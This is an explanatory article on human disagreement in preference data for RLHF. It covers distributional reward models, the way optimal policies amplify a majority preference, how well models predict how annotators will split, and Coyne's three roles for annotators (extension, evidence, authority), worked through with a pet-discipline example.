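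Suppose the average difference between two responses is zero. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of people call the pair a tie. With a standard deviation of 2, about 23% strongly prefer the first response and 23% the second. The Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of 0.5 in both cases, so its output doesn't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement.

This reward model predicted individual preferences about as accurately as a standard one. It was better than the standard models at identifying pairs that divided annotators, but still weak, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

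Two later papers address limitations of this approach. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that preference labels alone can't determine both the averages and the variances. One reason is that doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The paper adds anchors as fixed reference points. A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it describes two opposing camps poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows several peaks, and it predicts them more often for examples where people disagree strongly.

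Even with a perfect reward model, the policy doesn't preserve the split in people's preferences. Suppose 55% of people prefer the first of two responses, and the reference model writes both equally often. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the first response 88% of the time. The developer therefore has to decide whether the policy should follow the majority, vary its answers or ask the user. AI judges may discourage asking. On unclear prompts, Zhang and colleagues' judge gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked for clarification.

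### Does reasoning help predict disagreement?

Whether reasoning helps a model predict disagreement depends on how the model was trained. On items that divided people, Ni and colleagues found that reasoning first improved chat models' predictions of the split in 70% of matched comparisons. Models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers did worse than chat models, and longer reasoning didn't clearly help them. The researchers read 40 items on which the two kinds of model differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning models' output treated the instructions as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat models' output took account of people's different backgrounds.

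The form of the question mattered more. In 98% of comparisons, asking a model what share of people would choose a label was more accurate on divided items than sampling ten answers and counting them. Running a judge repeatedly is therefore a poor way to estimate how people would split.

Training on human labels can help a model predict disagreement, but the evidence is better for hate speech than for HelpSteer2. On hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55 for a fine-tuned model and 0.46 for the best prompted one. On the divided HelpSteer2 pairs, a small model fine-tuned on human labels missed the true split by 9 points on average, compared with 18 for the best prompted model. This result is misleading because HelpSteer2 has at most five annotators per pair, so these splits are either even or three to two, and answering "50%" every time would miss by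 no more than 10 points. On random HelpSteer2 pairs, the fine-tuned model's predictions had almost no correlation with actual disagreement.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, found that disagreement over offensive language is moderately predictable from the text. But their models often underestimated disagreement on items where people held opposing views, which are the items a developer would most want to find.

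### What human labels are for

Whether a disagreement is an error depends on what the label is supposed to represent. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators:

- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide themselves.
- **Evidence:** annotators help to establish a fact, which may be a fact about the world or about what a community thinks.
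- **Authority:** annotators have a right to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

In one pair from *Diverging Preferences*, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects physical discipline as unacceptable, and the other lists some methods. Suppose an annotator chooses the list, an AI judge gives the rejection a 90% chance of being better, and a representative group of 100 people splits 55 to 45 in favor of the rejection.

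If the annotator's job is to extend the designers' judgement, the company's policy determines which label is correct. If that policy requires the model to answer legal questions without lecturing the user, and the listed methods are legal, then the AI label is wrong and the developer should correct it, even though most of the group agrees with the judge.

If the label is evidence about whether the listed methods are safe for animals, veterinary knowledge can show whether the label is right. If vets find that the methods cause injuries, the annotator and the 45 people who made the same choice are wrong, and the developer should correct the human label.

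If the label is evidence about public opinion, neither choice is wrong, but the judge's confidence should be 55% instead of 90%. Removing the annotator's label would make the estimate of public opinion worse.

If the group has authority, its decision stands because of who made it. Under majority rule, the model should reject the idea, but the annotator in the minority hasn't made a mistake, and nobody should change that label. The AI judge agrees with the result, but its verdict doesn't count as a vote. If six members of the majority changed sides, the model would have to give the list, even though nobody had shown that the judge was wrong.

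Filtering out bad labels makes sense when a fact or the designers' policy provides a standard, and matching the spread of ratings makes sense if the aim is to describe public opinion. Neither method gives an AI judge authority, because predicting how people would vote isn't the same as letting them decide. Coyne does describe one role for AI, which is to apply principles written by a representative group.

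Developers often mix these roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, followed their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them. Screening for agreement is consistent with extension, but it would undermine any claim by the company that the annotators represent the public. Coyne adds that a single annotator has no authority to represent the public, and that a group has it only if its members are a random or representative sample and the developer agrees to be bound by their judgments. Most paid annotation work doesn't meet those conditions.

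Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each quality. The designers can decide on tone, people with relevant knowledge can check a medicine's dose, a sample of the community can show what it finds offensive, and a representative group can decide how the model handles political controversy. For the pet question, a developer could ask vets about injuries and a representative group about whether the model should answer such questions at all. When the answers conflict, someone still has to decide how much each one counts, and Coyne notes that this raises the same question of whose judgement to follow.
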